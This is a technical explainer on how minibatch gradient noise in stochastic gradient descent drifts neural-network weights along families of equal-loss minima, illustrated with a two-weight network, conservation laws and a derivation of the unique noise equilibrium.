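# How gradient noise in stochastic gradient descent selects among equal-loss minima

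## Equal-loss minima and the choice gradient descent makes among them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. In practice, nearly all networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. SGD improves the weights in small steps and estimates the direction of each step from a few randomly drawn examples, so every step contains a random error, the gradient noise. Usually, infinitely many settings of the weights give the same function and therefore the same loss, which is the error on the training data. The loss alone therefore cannot explain why training ends at one of these settings and not another. With plain gradient descent, the starting point determines which setting training reaches. With SGD, gradient noise can override the starting point's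 influence and favour particular settings.

### Loss, gradient and noise

Write θ for the vector of all the weights and z = (x, y) for a training example, an input x with its target y. The per-sample loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how far the network's output on x lies from y, and the loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over the data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of L with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so gradient descent (GD) steps the opposite way, again and again:

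θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. As η shrinks toward zero and the number of steps grows to match, the sequence of points approaches a smooth curve that solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This limit is called gradient flow. Most exact results about training start there because calculus applies to it directly.

A GD step uses the gradient on all the data, the "full batch". SGD instead draws a random minibatch of S examples and averages only their gradients. The average over the minibatch equals ∇L in expectation, and gradient noise is the difference between the two on a particular draw. How large it is, and in which directions, depends on how much the gradients of single examples disagree. The gradient noise covariance records this disagreement:

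Σ(θ) = E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] − ∇L ∇Lᵀ

Here E is the average over the data. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the gradient in each weight, and the other entries measure how the gradients in two weights vary together. Averaging the gradient over a batch of S independent examples divides the covariance by S. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the learning rate η and the batch size S into one number, the noise strength σ² = η/(2S), so doubling the learning rate changes σ² as much as halving the batch size does.

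### Changes of the weights that leave the loss alone

A hidden neuron with the ReLU activation, max(0, s), contributes u·max(0, wᵀx) to the next layer, where x is its input, w its incoming weights and u its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by any positive λ and dividing w by λ leaves this contribution unchanged, because max(0, s/λ) = max(0, s)/λ. For example, an incoming weight of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 gives 6·max(0, x), and so does an incoming weight of 1 with an outgoing weight of 6. Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network can be rescaled this way independently.

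Normalization also produces equal-loss minima. Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, subtracts the minibatch mean from a neuron's input and divides the result by the minibatch standard deviation. Doubling the weights that produce the input doubles the input, its mean and its standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels. The output therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, not its length.

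When two layers of weights have no activation between them, the network multiplies its input by a product of matrices, UW. Inserting any invertible matrix B and its inverse between U and W leaves the product unchanged, since (UB)(B⁻¹W) = UW. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that the same symmetry occurs in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, because their attention layers use the "query" and "key" weights only through such a product.

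These cases share one definition. A symmetry is a set of transformations Q_ρ, one for each real number ρ near zero, that changes θ continuously, starts from no change at ρ = 0, and satisfies

ℓ(Q_ρ(θ), z) = ℓ(θ, z) for every example z.

The symmetric family of θ is the set of all weight settings that a symmetry connects to θ. If θ minimizes the loss, every member of its family does too, so the minimum is a curve or a surface instead of a point. The symmetry keeps the loss on each example the same, which is a stronger condition than keeping the average loss the same.

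For small ρ, the transformation changes the weights by about ρAθ, where the symmetric matrix A is called the generator. For the ReLU neuron, A is diagonal, with +1 for each outgoing weight, −1 for each incoming weight and 0 for the rest of the network, so a small positive ρ lengthens u and shortens w. For normalized weights, A is the identity matrix, so the weights move directly away from the origin. For the matrix product, taking B = I + ρK, where K is a symmetric matrix, changes U by ρUK and W by about −ρKW.

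Some equal-loss changes do not fit this form. Swapping two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, but the swap is a jump from one setting of the weights to another and does not provide a continuous path between them. Adding a constant to all of a network's final scores does not change the probabilities that softmax computes from them, but the corresponding change to the weights is a fixed vector, not a multiple of Aθ. Large networks can also have flat directions that come from no known symmetry.

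### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit without an activation, and one output, so the network computes uwx, where the weights u and w are single numbers. The target is y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The best prediction of y from x is x itself, because no function of x can predict the label noise ε. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this network in *Learning the identity* as the one-dimensional case of a larger problem, writing each weight as 1 plus a learned correction.

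The per-sample loss is ℓ = (y − uwx)². The error y − uwx equals (1 − uw)x + ε, and when one squares it and averages, the cross term drops out:

L = (1 − uw)² + 1

The loss reaches its minimum of 1 wherever uw = 1. This is a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all lie on it and all compute the identity function. The symmetry multiplies u by λ and divides w by λ, so the generator has +1 and −1 on its diagonal and Aθ = (u, −w). (With a finite sample the minima lie on uw = c for some c close to 1, and the analysis goes through unchanged.)

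### The quantity that gradient flow conserves

Since the per-sample loss does not change along a symmetric family, its slope in that direction is zero. Differentiating the definition of symmetry at ρ = 0 gives exactly this:

∇ℓ(θ, z) · Aθ = 0 for every example z

Every per-sample gradient is perpendicular to the family. Now define C = ½θᵀAθ. Because A is symmetric, the gradient of C is Aθ, and the chain rule along gradient flow gives

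dC/dt = Aθ · dθ/dt = −Aθ · ∇L = 0,

where the last step holds because ∇L is an average of vectors that are all perpendicular to Aθ. So C keeps its initial value for the whole of training, whatever the data. (Ziyin and colleagues define C without the ½, which alters only constants.) The argument resembles Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conserved quantities such as energy from symmetries.

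For a ReLU neuron, C is half the difference between the squared lengths of its outgoing and incoming weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that this difference stays constant at every hidden neuron of a ReLU or linear network of any depth. If the weights start small, C starts near zero, so gradient flow keeps the layers at similar magnitudes without an explicit penalty. For normalized weights, C is half the squared length, so gradient flow moves them on a sphere. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, combined these results in one theorem that also covers softmax, where the conserved quantity is a sum of weights and the motion stays on a flat plane.

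In the two-weight network the conserved quantity is u² − w², up to the factor ½. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already found it there. One can check it by hand: gradient flow gives du/dt = 2(1 − uw)w and dw/dt = 2(1 − uw)u, so u² and w² grow at the same rate. The weights slide along a curve of constant u² − w² until that curve meets uw = 1. Write k for the initial value of u² − w². Substituting w = 1/u then gives the endpoint:

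u² = (k + √(k² + 4))/2

The flow from (½, ½), where k = 0, ends at (1, 1). The flow from (2, 0), where k = 4, ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The sign of u + w never changes and determines which branch the flow reaches. If u + w starts at zero, the flow ends at the origin instead, an unstable stationary point where the loss is 2.

The starting point therefore determines which of the equal-loss solutions gradient flow returns. This has practical effects. Reviewing experiments on small two-layer networks, Zhao and colleagues report strong correlations between the conserved quantities and both the speed of convergence and the sharpness of the minimum, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around it.

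GD with a finite learning rate obeys the law only approximately. In the two-weight network, one GD step multiplies u² − w² by 1 − 4η²(1 − uw)². The correction is of order η² and vanishes as the weights approach the hyperbola, so a small learning rate barely shifts the endpoint. With a large learning rate, GD can enter a regime called the edge of stability, in which the largest curvature of the loss hovers near 2/η and the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, ran a two-weight model of this kind from three random starts. Gradient flow held u² − w² fixed up to numerical error, while GD changed it by an amount comparable to the quantity itself. The oscillations push the two weights toward equal magnitude but generally stop before the magnitudes are equal. The claim that gradient descent stops where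 its starting point leads therefore applies only to small steps.

### The same law for matrices

For two linear layers with product UW, each symmetric matrix K gives its own generator and its own conserved quantity, half the trace of K(UᵀU − WWᵀ). All of these stay constant at once only if the whole matrix does:

UᵀU − WWᵀ = constant

Its diagonal entries compare the squared lengths of each hidden unit's outgoing and incoming weights. Its off-diagonal entries compare the overlap between two units' outgoing weights with the overlap between their incoming weights. Arora and colleagues had proved the conservation law for fully linear networks, and Du and colleagues showed that it holds for any two consecutive layers with no activation between them. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) derive the law for the query and key matrices of an attention layer. They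 also prove that adding a skip connection, which passes a block's input around the block, does not change the block's conservation laws.

When the weights are matrices, a continuous symmetry doesn't always give an independent conservation law. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works through a network with two 2×2 layers, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. The symmetry without a law is rotation, where B rotates the hidden units into each other. Its generator A is antisymmetric, so θᵀAθ is zero at every θ and doesn't constrain the endpoint. Gradient flow still leads from each starting point to one endpoint, but the conserved quantities only narrow it down to a curve of candidates within the symmetric family. In the two-weight network, they narrow it down to a single point on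 each branch.

### The full-batch step and the minibatch step on the hyperbola

Both components of ∇L contain the factor 1 − uw, so the full-batch gradient is zero at every point of the hyperbola uw = 1. Once GD reaches any of these points, it stays there. Arditi and colleagues write that gradient flow would "stop wherever it lands".

A single example gives a different result. On the hyperbola the error y − uwx is just ε, and the per-sample gradient is

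∇ℓ = (−2εxw, −2εxu).

The gradient averages to zero because ε and x are independent with mean zero, but for a particular example it is zero only if ε or x is. Since ε²x² averages to 1, the gradient in u has variance 4w², the gradient in w has variance 4u², and their covariance is 4uw = 4. Both variances are 4 at (1, 1), while at (2, ½) they are 1 and 16. A minibatch of S examples divides these numbers by S, which reduces the noise but never removes it. Without label noise (ε = 0), the network would fit every example exactly at any point on the hyperbola, so all the minibatch gradients would be zero and SGD would stop just as GD does.

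Minibatch gradients obey the same constraint as the full gradient. Each is perpendicular to Aθ, so Σ·Aθ = 0, and the noise has no component along the hyperbola at the point where SGD takes the step. Kunin and colleagues inferred that gradient noise doesn't change the flow in these directions, but added that noise and finite steps can interact in ways that need more analysis. A bound from Marcotte and colleagues allows such an effect. If the gradients stay bounded, the expected change in a quantity like C after n steps of SGD is at most a constant times η²n, which keeps growing throughout training if the learning rate is fixed.

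GD starting at the point (2, ½) stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of one example, SGD steps to (2.01, 0.54) if the example has εx = 1 and to (1.99, 0.46) if it has εx = −1. The two steps are equal and opposite, yet both lower u² − w² from 3.75 to 3.7485.

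## How gradient noise moves weights along a family of equal-loss solutions

The two opposite steps from (2, ½) lower u² − w² by the same amount because the change depends on the square of the gradient, which is the same for both. This holds for every symmetry with a generator A, and a short calculation gives the size of the change.

### The change in C over one step

SGD computes a minibatch gradient g and moves the weights by Δθ = −ηg. Substituting θ − ηg for θ in C = ½θᵀAθ and multiplying out gives

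ΔC = −η gᵀAθ + ½η² gᵀAg.

Since g is perpendicular to Aθ, the first term is zero and only the second remains:

ΔC = ½η² gᵀAg.

This is exact for any learning rate and any minibatch, because C is quadratic and the expansion has no further terms.

On a single step, ΔC depends on which examples SGD happened to draw. Its average follows from the average of ggᵀ, which for S independent examples is ∇L∇Lᵀ + Σ/S:

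E[ΔC] = ½η² ∇LᵀA∇L + (η²/2S) Tr[ΣA]

Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term comes from the full-batch gradient and disappears at a minimum, where ∇L = 0. The second comes from the disagreement between examples and remains there if the examples still disagree. For a comparison with gradient flow, let one unit of time be 1/η steps, so that each step lasts a time η. Dividing by η gives the rate of change at a minimum:

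dC/dt = σ² Tr[ΣA], with σ² = η/(2S)

This is the noise drift, which Ziyin and colleagues call the "Noether flow". (Their constants differ by factors of two from one equation to another. The prefactor σ² is the right one for C = ½θᵀAθ.)

Adding up the one-step changes should reproduce C at any point in training. Kunin and colleagues checked a continuous version of this sum on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, trained for 100 passes over Tiny ImageNet with η = 0.1 and S = 256. They tracked the difference between the squared weight norms of two neighbouring layers. The accumulated difference in squared gradients, combined with the effect of weight decay, matched the measured curves almost perfectly. They took the gradients from the training run itself, so the test confirms the sum but doesn't show that one can predict the drift in advance.

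### Why a tangent step changes C

The simplest example is normalized weights, where only the direction of the weight vector affects the loss. Every gradient is then tangent to a circle around the origin (a sphere, with more than two weights), so a straight step in either direction along the tangent ends outside the circle. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of length η‖g‖ from radius r ends at radius √(r² + η²‖g‖²). Gradient flow stays on the circle because it changes direction continuously.

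Kunin and colleagues illustrate this "centrifugal" effect with a point that should move around a circle at constant speed. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the radius by √1.01, or about 1.005. One lap takes about 63 steps, and by the end the radius has grown by 37 percent.

For normalized weights, A is the identity matrix, so noise in any direction increases C. Other generators have eigenvalues of both signs. If n₁, n₂, … are the unit eigenvectors of A and μ₁, μ₂, … their eigenvalues, then

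Tr[ΣA] = Σᵢ μᵢ nᵢᵀΣnᵢ,

where the sum runs over i and nᵢᵀΣnᵢ is the variance of the gradient along nᵢ. A variance can't be negative, so the sign of each term is the sign of its eigenvalue. Noise along directions with positive eigenvalues raises C, and noise along directions with negative eigenvalues lowers it.

The two-weight network has one direction of each kind, since C = ½(u² − w²). Random steps in u increase u² on average, which raises C, and random steps in w increase w² on average, which lowers it. The two effects are unequal because the gradient in each weight is proportional to the other weight. At (2, ½) the gradient variance is 1 in u and 16 in w, so the noise increases w² sixteen times as fast as u², and C falls. At (½, 2) the variance is 16 in u and 1 in w, so C rises.

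### From a change in C to a move along the hyperbola

Noise can make u smaller even though it increases both u² and w², because it also pushes the weights off the hyperbola uw = 1, and the gradient of L brings them back.

The two steps from (2, ½) end on opposite sides of the hyperbola, with uw at about 1.09 and 0.92, but at the same value of C = u² − w². Gradient flow from either point would therefore return to the hyperbola at the same place, about (1.9996, 0.5001). The noise changes C, and the gradient then restores uw without restoring C, so the weights move slightly along the family.

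The resulting move is small. In this example, u falls by about 0.0004, whereas the noisy step changed w by 0.04. In practice, each minibatch gradient contains both the noise and the restoring force, so SGD doesn't alternate between one noisy step and a full return. The same calculation still applies, because the one-step formula for C holds wherever the weights are.

### The two-weight network over 10,000 steps

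For this network one can follow u² − w² exactly. Write e = y − uwx for the error on one example. The gradient is (−2exw, −2exu), so an SGD step with S = 1 changes u to u + aw and w to w + au, where a = 2ηex. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (u² − w²) = (1 − a²) · old (u² − w²).

No step increases the size of the imbalance unless a² exceeds 2, which would take an extreme training example at this learning rate. On the hyperbola, the error e equals the label noise ε, and a² averages 4η² because ε²x² averages 1. Each step therefore multiplies C by about 1 − 4η² on average, or exp(−4η²) to the same accuracy. The drift formula gives the same result because Tr[ΣA] = 4w² − 4u² = −8C, so dC/dt = −8σ²C.

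With η = 0.01, the factor is 0.9996 per step. The half-life of C is ln 2/(4η²), or about 1,730 steps. Starting from (2, ½), the formula predicts the following positions on the hyperbola:

| Steps | u² − w² | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.51 | 1.69 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Arditi and colleagues ran SGD four times on this problem with the same learning rate and batch size. Each run fell quickly onto the hyperbola, then drifted slowly along it and settled near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the branch it had reached.

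Real runs differ from the table in two ways. First, ε²x² varies from example to example, so runs differ from one another, though the variation mostly averages out over many steps. If x and ε are Gaussian, as in the runs of Arditi and colleagues, the spread in C between runs after one half-life is only about 5 percent. Second, SGD fluctuates around the hyperbola, which makes the errors slightly larger than ε alone and speeds up the decay by roughly 15 percent near (2, ½) and 6 percent near (1, 1).

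The weights approach the hyperbola much faster than they move along it. A full-batch step multiplies the gap 1 − uw by about 1 − 2η(u² + w²). Near (2, ½) this factor is 0.915, so the gap shrinks to about a third of its size in a dozen steps. SGD needs more than 2,500 steps to shrink C by the same proportion. The loss therefore levels off almost at once, while the weights are still moving along the hyperbola.

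### The continuous model and its second-order term

Much of the theory replaces SGD by a stochastic differential equation, a differential equation with a random term:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2σ²Σ) dW

The first term is gradient flow. In the second, W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over separate intervals are independent, each with variance equal to the length of its interval. The matrix √(2σ²Σ) gives these increments the size and directions of gradient noise. One SGD step has noise covariance η²Σ/S and lasts a time η. Since 2σ² = η/S, the random term's covariance over that time, 2σ²Σ · η, is also η²Σ/S. Other authors absorb the batch size into the covariance. For example, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, define Σ for minibatch gradients, so their prefactor is η instead of η/S.

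Along a smooth path, only the first-order term ∇C · dθ contributes to the change in C over a short time dt. The second-order term is of order (dt)², and the sum of these terms goes to zero as the time steps shrink. With Brownian motion, the sum does not go to zero, because an increment over a time dt has a typical size of √dt, so its square is of order dt. If one divides a unit of time into N intervals, each squared increment averages 1/N, and the N squares add up to about 1 however large N is.

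Itô's lemma is the chain rule with this second-order term included. Applied to C, it gives

dC = ∇C · dθ + ½ Tr[2σ²Σ ∇²C] dt.

The gradient of C is Aθ, which is perpendicular both to ∇L and to the noise, so the first term is zero. The second-derivative matrix ∇²C is A, which leaves

dC/dt = σ² Tr[ΣA].

The continuous model thus gives the same drift as the discrete calculation at a minimum, with the square of a Brownian increment in place of the square of a finite step. However, the equation for dC contains no random term, so the position θ determines the rate of change of C. In discrete SGD, the change also depends on the minibatch, and the drift formula gives only its average. This randomness causes the 5 percent spread between runs in the two-weight network.

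### Which algorithms drift

The one-step formula separates the effects of finite steps and minibatch noise, which are easy to confuse. The table gives the average rate of change of C per unit of time.

| Algorithm | Before convergence | At a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0 | 0 |
| GD with finite steps | ½η ∇LᵀA∇L | 0 |
| SGD | ½η ∇LᵀA∇L + σ² Tr[ΣA] | σ² Tr[ΣA] |
| Continuous model of SGD | σ² Tr[ΣA] | σ² Tr[ΣA] |

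GD drifts, but the drift stops as it converges. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, writes the total drift of GD in ReLU networks as η² times a sum of gradient differences between layers. The sum has a simple form when training splits into independent directions. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, GD multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the squared gradient shrinks by the square of that factor. Over a long run, the squared gradients add up to a constant divided by ηλ(2 − ηλ). Multiplying by η² gives a total drift of order η, however long training lasts. The formula applies only below the edge of stability, where the error shrinks at each step.

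In the two-weight network this total is tiny. If GD starts at (2, 0) with η = 0.01, it lowers u² − w² by about a quarter of a percent before it reaches the hyperbola, and then C stops changing. SGD with S = 1 produces the same relative change about every six steps for as long as training continues. Its drift therefore grows in proportion to η² times the number of steps, which is the growth allowed by Marcotte and colleagues' bound.

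At the edge of stability, GD oscillates, which keeps the gradient from vanishing and can change C substantially. The oscillations last only while the curvature is too high for the learning rate. For the loss ½(uv − y)², Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that a solution is stable only if the absolute value of the imbalance u² − v² is at most 2√(1/η² − y²). With η = 0.01 and y = 1, this limit is about 200, so oscillations can reduce an imbalance of 300 to below the limit but never start at an imbalance of 3.75.

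Ziyin and colleagues write that one could regard the finite step size as the essential cause of the drift, since gradient flow is the only one of the four algorithms without drift. They also found that models reach the points where the drift vanishes much more easily with SGD than with GD. The formula explains both observations. A finite step produces the second-order term, but at a minimum the term is zero unless the minibatch gradient differs from the full one. GD can therefore stay at any minimum, while SGD can stay only at some. In one experiment, they trained two small networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are rescaled together. The norm of the weights rose steadily under SGD but appeared constant under GD, where it must have risen by too little to matter.

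The continuous model lacks the term ½η ∇LᵀA∇L, so it misses the part of the drift that comes from the full-batch gradient. This part is negligible when batches are small and the network has nearly converged, but it can exceed the noise term early in training with very large batches, because the noise term shrinks as 1/S and the full-batch term doesn't.

### Fast and slow drift

Gradient descent and noise drift run at different speeds. Measured in units of 1/η steps, the time that the weights take to approach a minimum hardly depends on σ². The speed of the drift is proportional to σ², so the time it needs is proportional to 1/σ². (Ziyin and colleagues print this second time as proportional to σ² itself, but their drift equation and their conclusions require the inverse.)

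If σ² is small, in what Ziyin and colleagues call the slow-equilibrium phase, the weights first descend to whichever minimum their starting point leads to, almost as they would under gradient flow, and then drift along the family. If σ² is large, in the fast-equilibrium phase, the drift finishes before the loss stops falling. The noise along opposing directions then stays nearly balanced for most of training, and C follows the balance point as the network learns. The starting value of C therefore has little effect, even if the network never reaches a minimum.

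Which regime applies depends on Σ as well as σ², because both affect the drift. In the two-weight network, doubling the variance of the label noise speeds up the drift as much as doubling σ² does. With label noise of variance one, this network is always in the slow regime near its minima. At (1, 1), the drift with S = 1 would be as fast as the descent only at a learning rate of about 1, but GD already becomes unstable there at a learning rate of ½.

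The drift is even more sensitive to the learning rate when counted in steps. The half-life in the two-weight network is S ln 2/(4η²) steps. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the half-life from 1,730 steps to 173,000, and keeping η at 0.01 but raising the batch size to 64 raises it to about 111,000. A short run with a small learning rate or a large batch can therefore end long before the noise has had much effect, so its solution will still reflect the starting point.

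For a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger batch also means fewer steps, so the accumulated drift is proportional to η²/S². The drift per pass therefore stays the same under the common rule of thumb of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

Experiments that compare learning rates have to allow for this, or the runs with small learning rates will appear to have settled elsewhere. In one such comparison, Arditi and colleagues kept η² × steps / batch size at 20. With batches of 8, this took 400,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.02, 1.6 million at 0.01 and 6.4 million at 0.005.

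## The condition for equilibrium, and why each family has one

At a minimum of the loss, gradient noise changes C at the rate σ²Tr[ΣA]. The drift therefore stops where

Tr[ΣA] = 0.

Ziyin and colleagues call such a point a noise equilibrium. They prove that a symmetric family with noisy gradients has exactly one, counting limits at infinity, and that the drift leads towards it from both sides.

### What the condition balances

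Write sᵢ = nᵢᵀΣnᵢ for the variance of the gradient along nᵢ, the eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μᵢ. Since Tr[ΣA] is the sum of all the μᵢsᵢ, the condition says that

the sum of μᵢsᵢ over positive eigenvalues = the sum of |μᵢ|sᵢ over negative eigenvalues.

For a ReLU neuron the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so at equilibrium the gradient noise has the same total variance in the outgoing weights as in the incoming weights. In the two-weight network, the variances 4w² and 4u² are equal on the hyperbola only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

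When the generator's eigenvalues differ in size, the incoming and outgoing weights have unequal noise at equilibrium. If a neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU, halving its incoming weights divides its activation by four, so the outgoing weights must grow fourfold to compensate. The generator then has eigenvalue +2 for each outgoing weight and −1 for each incoming weight, and at equilibrium the incoming weights have twice as much noise as the outgoing ones. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) derive this rule for neurons that raise their input to any power d, with d replacing 2, and point out that the factor compounds with depth. In a deep network of squaring neurons, the noise would double with each layer back toward the input.

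### Adding weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty γ‖θ‖² to the loss, with gradient 2γθ. Unlike the gradient of the original loss, this one is generally not perpendicular to Aθ, so it changes C directly, at the rate −2γθᵀAθ = −4γC. The total rate of change is

dC/dt = −4γC + σ²Tr[ΣA],

and the equilibrium condition becomes

4γC = σ²Tr[ΣA].

With weight decay, the noise no longer has to balance exactly, because weight decay pulls C towards zero and a remaining imbalance in the noise can hold C at some other value. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that strong weight decay makes |C| small and strong noise makes it large. Strong noise has this effect only if the noise would balance at a nonzero C without weight decay. In the two-weight network, noise and weight decay both pull C to zero.

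### How gradients change along a family

The proof that an equilibrium exists needs a formula for moving a finite distance along the family. Repeating the small move θ → θ + ρAθ many times gives

θ_λ = e^{λA}θ,

where λ measures how far the weights have moved. The matrix exponential e^{λA} has the same eigenvectors as A, and its eigenvalues are e^{λμᵢ}. For a ReLU neuron it multiplies the outgoing weights by e^λ and the incoming weights by e^{−λ}. Negative values of λ do the reverse.

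The loss on each example is the same at θ_λ as at θ. Differentiating the equation ℓ(e^{λA}θ, z) = ℓ(θ, z) with respect to θ gives e^{λA}∇ℓ(θ_λ, z) = ∇ℓ(θ, z), so

∇ℓ(θ_λ, z) = e^{−λA}∇ℓ(θ, z).

Gradients therefore scale inversely to weights. If a weight doubles, the same absolute change in it is half as large relative to the weight, so it affects the loss half as much. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (2, ½) changes the gradient on every example from (−2εx, −2εx) to (−εx, −4εx), which halves the u component and doubles the w component.

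The variance along nᵢ scales with the square of the gradient, so it changes from sᵢ to e^{−2λμᵢ}sᵢ. Adding up the directions gives

Tr[Σ(θ_λ)A] = Σᵢ μᵢsᵢe^{−2λμᵢ},

where the sum runs over i and the sᵢ are the variances at the starting point θ.

### One crossing per family

Differentiating this expression with respect to λ multiplies each term by −2μᵢ:

d/dλ Tr[Σ(θ_λ)A] = −2 Σᵢ μᵢ²sᵢe^{−2λμᵢ}

No term on the right is positive, so Tr[ΣA] never increases as λ increases. It strictly decreases if there is noise in at least one direction with μᵢ ≠ 0. It then equals zero at most once, so the family has at most one equilibrium.

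As λ → +∞, the terms of Tr[ΣA] with positive μᵢ vanish and those with negative μᵢ tend to −∞. As λ → −∞, the terms with negative μᵢ vanish and those with positive μᵢ tend to +∞. If the noise has components in directions with positive μᵢ and in directions with negative μᵢ, Tr[ΣA] therefore changes sign along the family and is zero at exactly one λ.

With weight decay the argument is almost the same. Moving along the family multiplies the weight component nᵢ·θ by e^{λμᵢ}, and therefore

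dC/dλ = ‖Aθ_λ‖² ≥ 0.

Since C rises with λ, the term −4γC falls, as does the noise term. The total drift is the sum of these two falling functions, so it again has at most one zero.

The same monotonicity makes the equilibrium attractive. Below the crossing the drift is positive, so C rises, which means that the weights move towards larger λ. Above the crossing the drift is negative and they move back. In the two-weight network, with λ measured from (1, 1), the numbers are as follows:

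| Point (u, w) | λ | Noise in u | Noise in w | Tr[ΣA] | TrΣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, 4) | −1.39 | 64 | 0.25 | 63.75 | 64.25 |
| (½, 2) | −0.69 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| (2, ½) | 0.69 | 1 | 16 | −15 | 17 |
| (4, ¼) | 1.39 | 0.25 | 64 | −63.75 | 64.25 |

The proof uses only the symmetry, and no other property of the architecture, the data or the form of the loss. Ziyin, Li and Ueda had earlier proved uniqueness for the rescaling of two groups of weights, the case with eigenvalues +1 and −1, in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023).

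The abstract of the 2024 paper calls the fixed point "initialization-independent". This is true within a family, but the starting point can affect which family the weights reach. Since e^{λA} multiplies u and w by positive numbers, the two branches of the hyperbola are separate families, each with its own equilibrium.

### Equilibria at infinity, and families without a unique one

If all the noise lies in directions with eigenvalues of the same sign, Tr[ΣA] approaches zero without reaching it. For normalized weights, Tr[Σ(θ_λ)A] = e^{−2λ}TrΣ, which is positive at every finite λ, so without weight decay their norm keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With weight decay, equilibrium occurs at a finite norm, because the inward pull of the decay strengthens as the weights grow while the noise weakens.

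The weights can stay finite even when the equilibrium is at infinite λ. Suppose the target in the two-weight network is pure noise, y = ε. The best product is then uw = 0, so the minima are the two axes. At a point (0, w), the gradient has variance 4w² in u and none in w. Moving along the family leaves u at zero and multiplies w by e^{−λ}, so Tr[ΣA] = 4w²e^{−2λ}, which reaches zero only in the limit λ → ∞, where w is also zero. The drift therefore shrinks w, even though w has no effect on the loss while u = 0. The equilibrium is the origin, which the family approaches but does not contain.

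The equilibrium is not unique when no direction with μᵢ ≠ 0 has any noise, as in a family where the network fits every training example exactly. Every point in the family is then an equilibrium, and without weight decay nothing selects among them.

### Solving the condition for a rescaling

Many symmetries multiply one group of weights, a, by e^λ and another, b, by e^{−λ}. Let s_a and s_b be the total noise variances in the two groups at the current point. Moving by λ changes them to e^{−2λ}s_a and e^{2λ}s_b. Setting these equal gives e^{4λ} = s_a/s_b, so the distance to the equilibrium is

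λ* = ¼ ln(s_a/s_b).

At (2, ½) the variances are s_u = 1 and s_w = 16, so λ* = ¼ ln(1/16) = −ln 2. The move halves u and doubles w, which gives (1, 1), as expected.

At equilibrium, both variances equal √(s_a s_b), which is 4 in this example. Each group's weights change by a factor equal to the fourth root of the ratio of the variances, so even a large imbalance requires only a modest rescaling. If one group's variance is 10,000 times the other's, each group's weights change by a factor of ten.

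With weight decay the same calculation gives

λ* = ¼ ln[(σ²s_a + 2γ‖b‖²)/(σ²s_b + 2γ‖a‖²)].

If γ = 0, this reduces to the previous formula. If there is no noise, the rescaling makes the two groups equal in norm. When both γ and the noise are nonzero, the solution is a compromise between equal noise and equal norms. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang obtain the same compromise for the layers of a ReLU network.

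### Why the equilibrium is the quietest point

The total noise TrΣ is the sum of the variances in all directions. Along the family it equals Σᵢ sᵢe^{−2λμᵢ}, and its derivative is

d/dλ TrΣ(θ_λ) = −2 Tr[Σ(θ_λ)A].

The total noise, TrΣ, is therefore stationary exactly where the noise balances. Its second derivative is 4 Σᵢ μᵢ²sᵢe^{−2λμᵢ}, which is never negative, so TrΣ is convex in λ and the stationary point is a minimum. Without weight decay, the equilibrium is the point in the family with the least gradient noise. In the table, TrΣ falls from 64.25 to 8 as the parameters approach (1, 1) from either side.

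Substituting the identity into the drift formula gives

dC/dt = −(σ²/2) d/dλ TrΣ.

So C always changes in the direction that lowers the total noise. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, prove this relation for any continuous symmetry with a conserved quantity, even when C is not quadratic. (The last line of their proof omits the minus sign, but the stated result includes it.) When C is not quadratic, the relation still gives the direction of the drift, but the convexity argument above does not apply because it relies on the exponential form of the family.

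The relation also gives the speed along the family. When the minima form a single curve, as in the two-weight network, the average motion, measured by distance along the curve, is gradient flow on (σ²/2)TrΣ. The noise therefore acts as a small second loss that determines the direction of motion only where the original loss is flat.

Weight decay fits the same picture because the derivative of ‖θ_λ‖² is 4C. The total drift is then minus the derivative of

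γ‖θ_λ‖² + (σ²/2)TrΣ(θ_λ),

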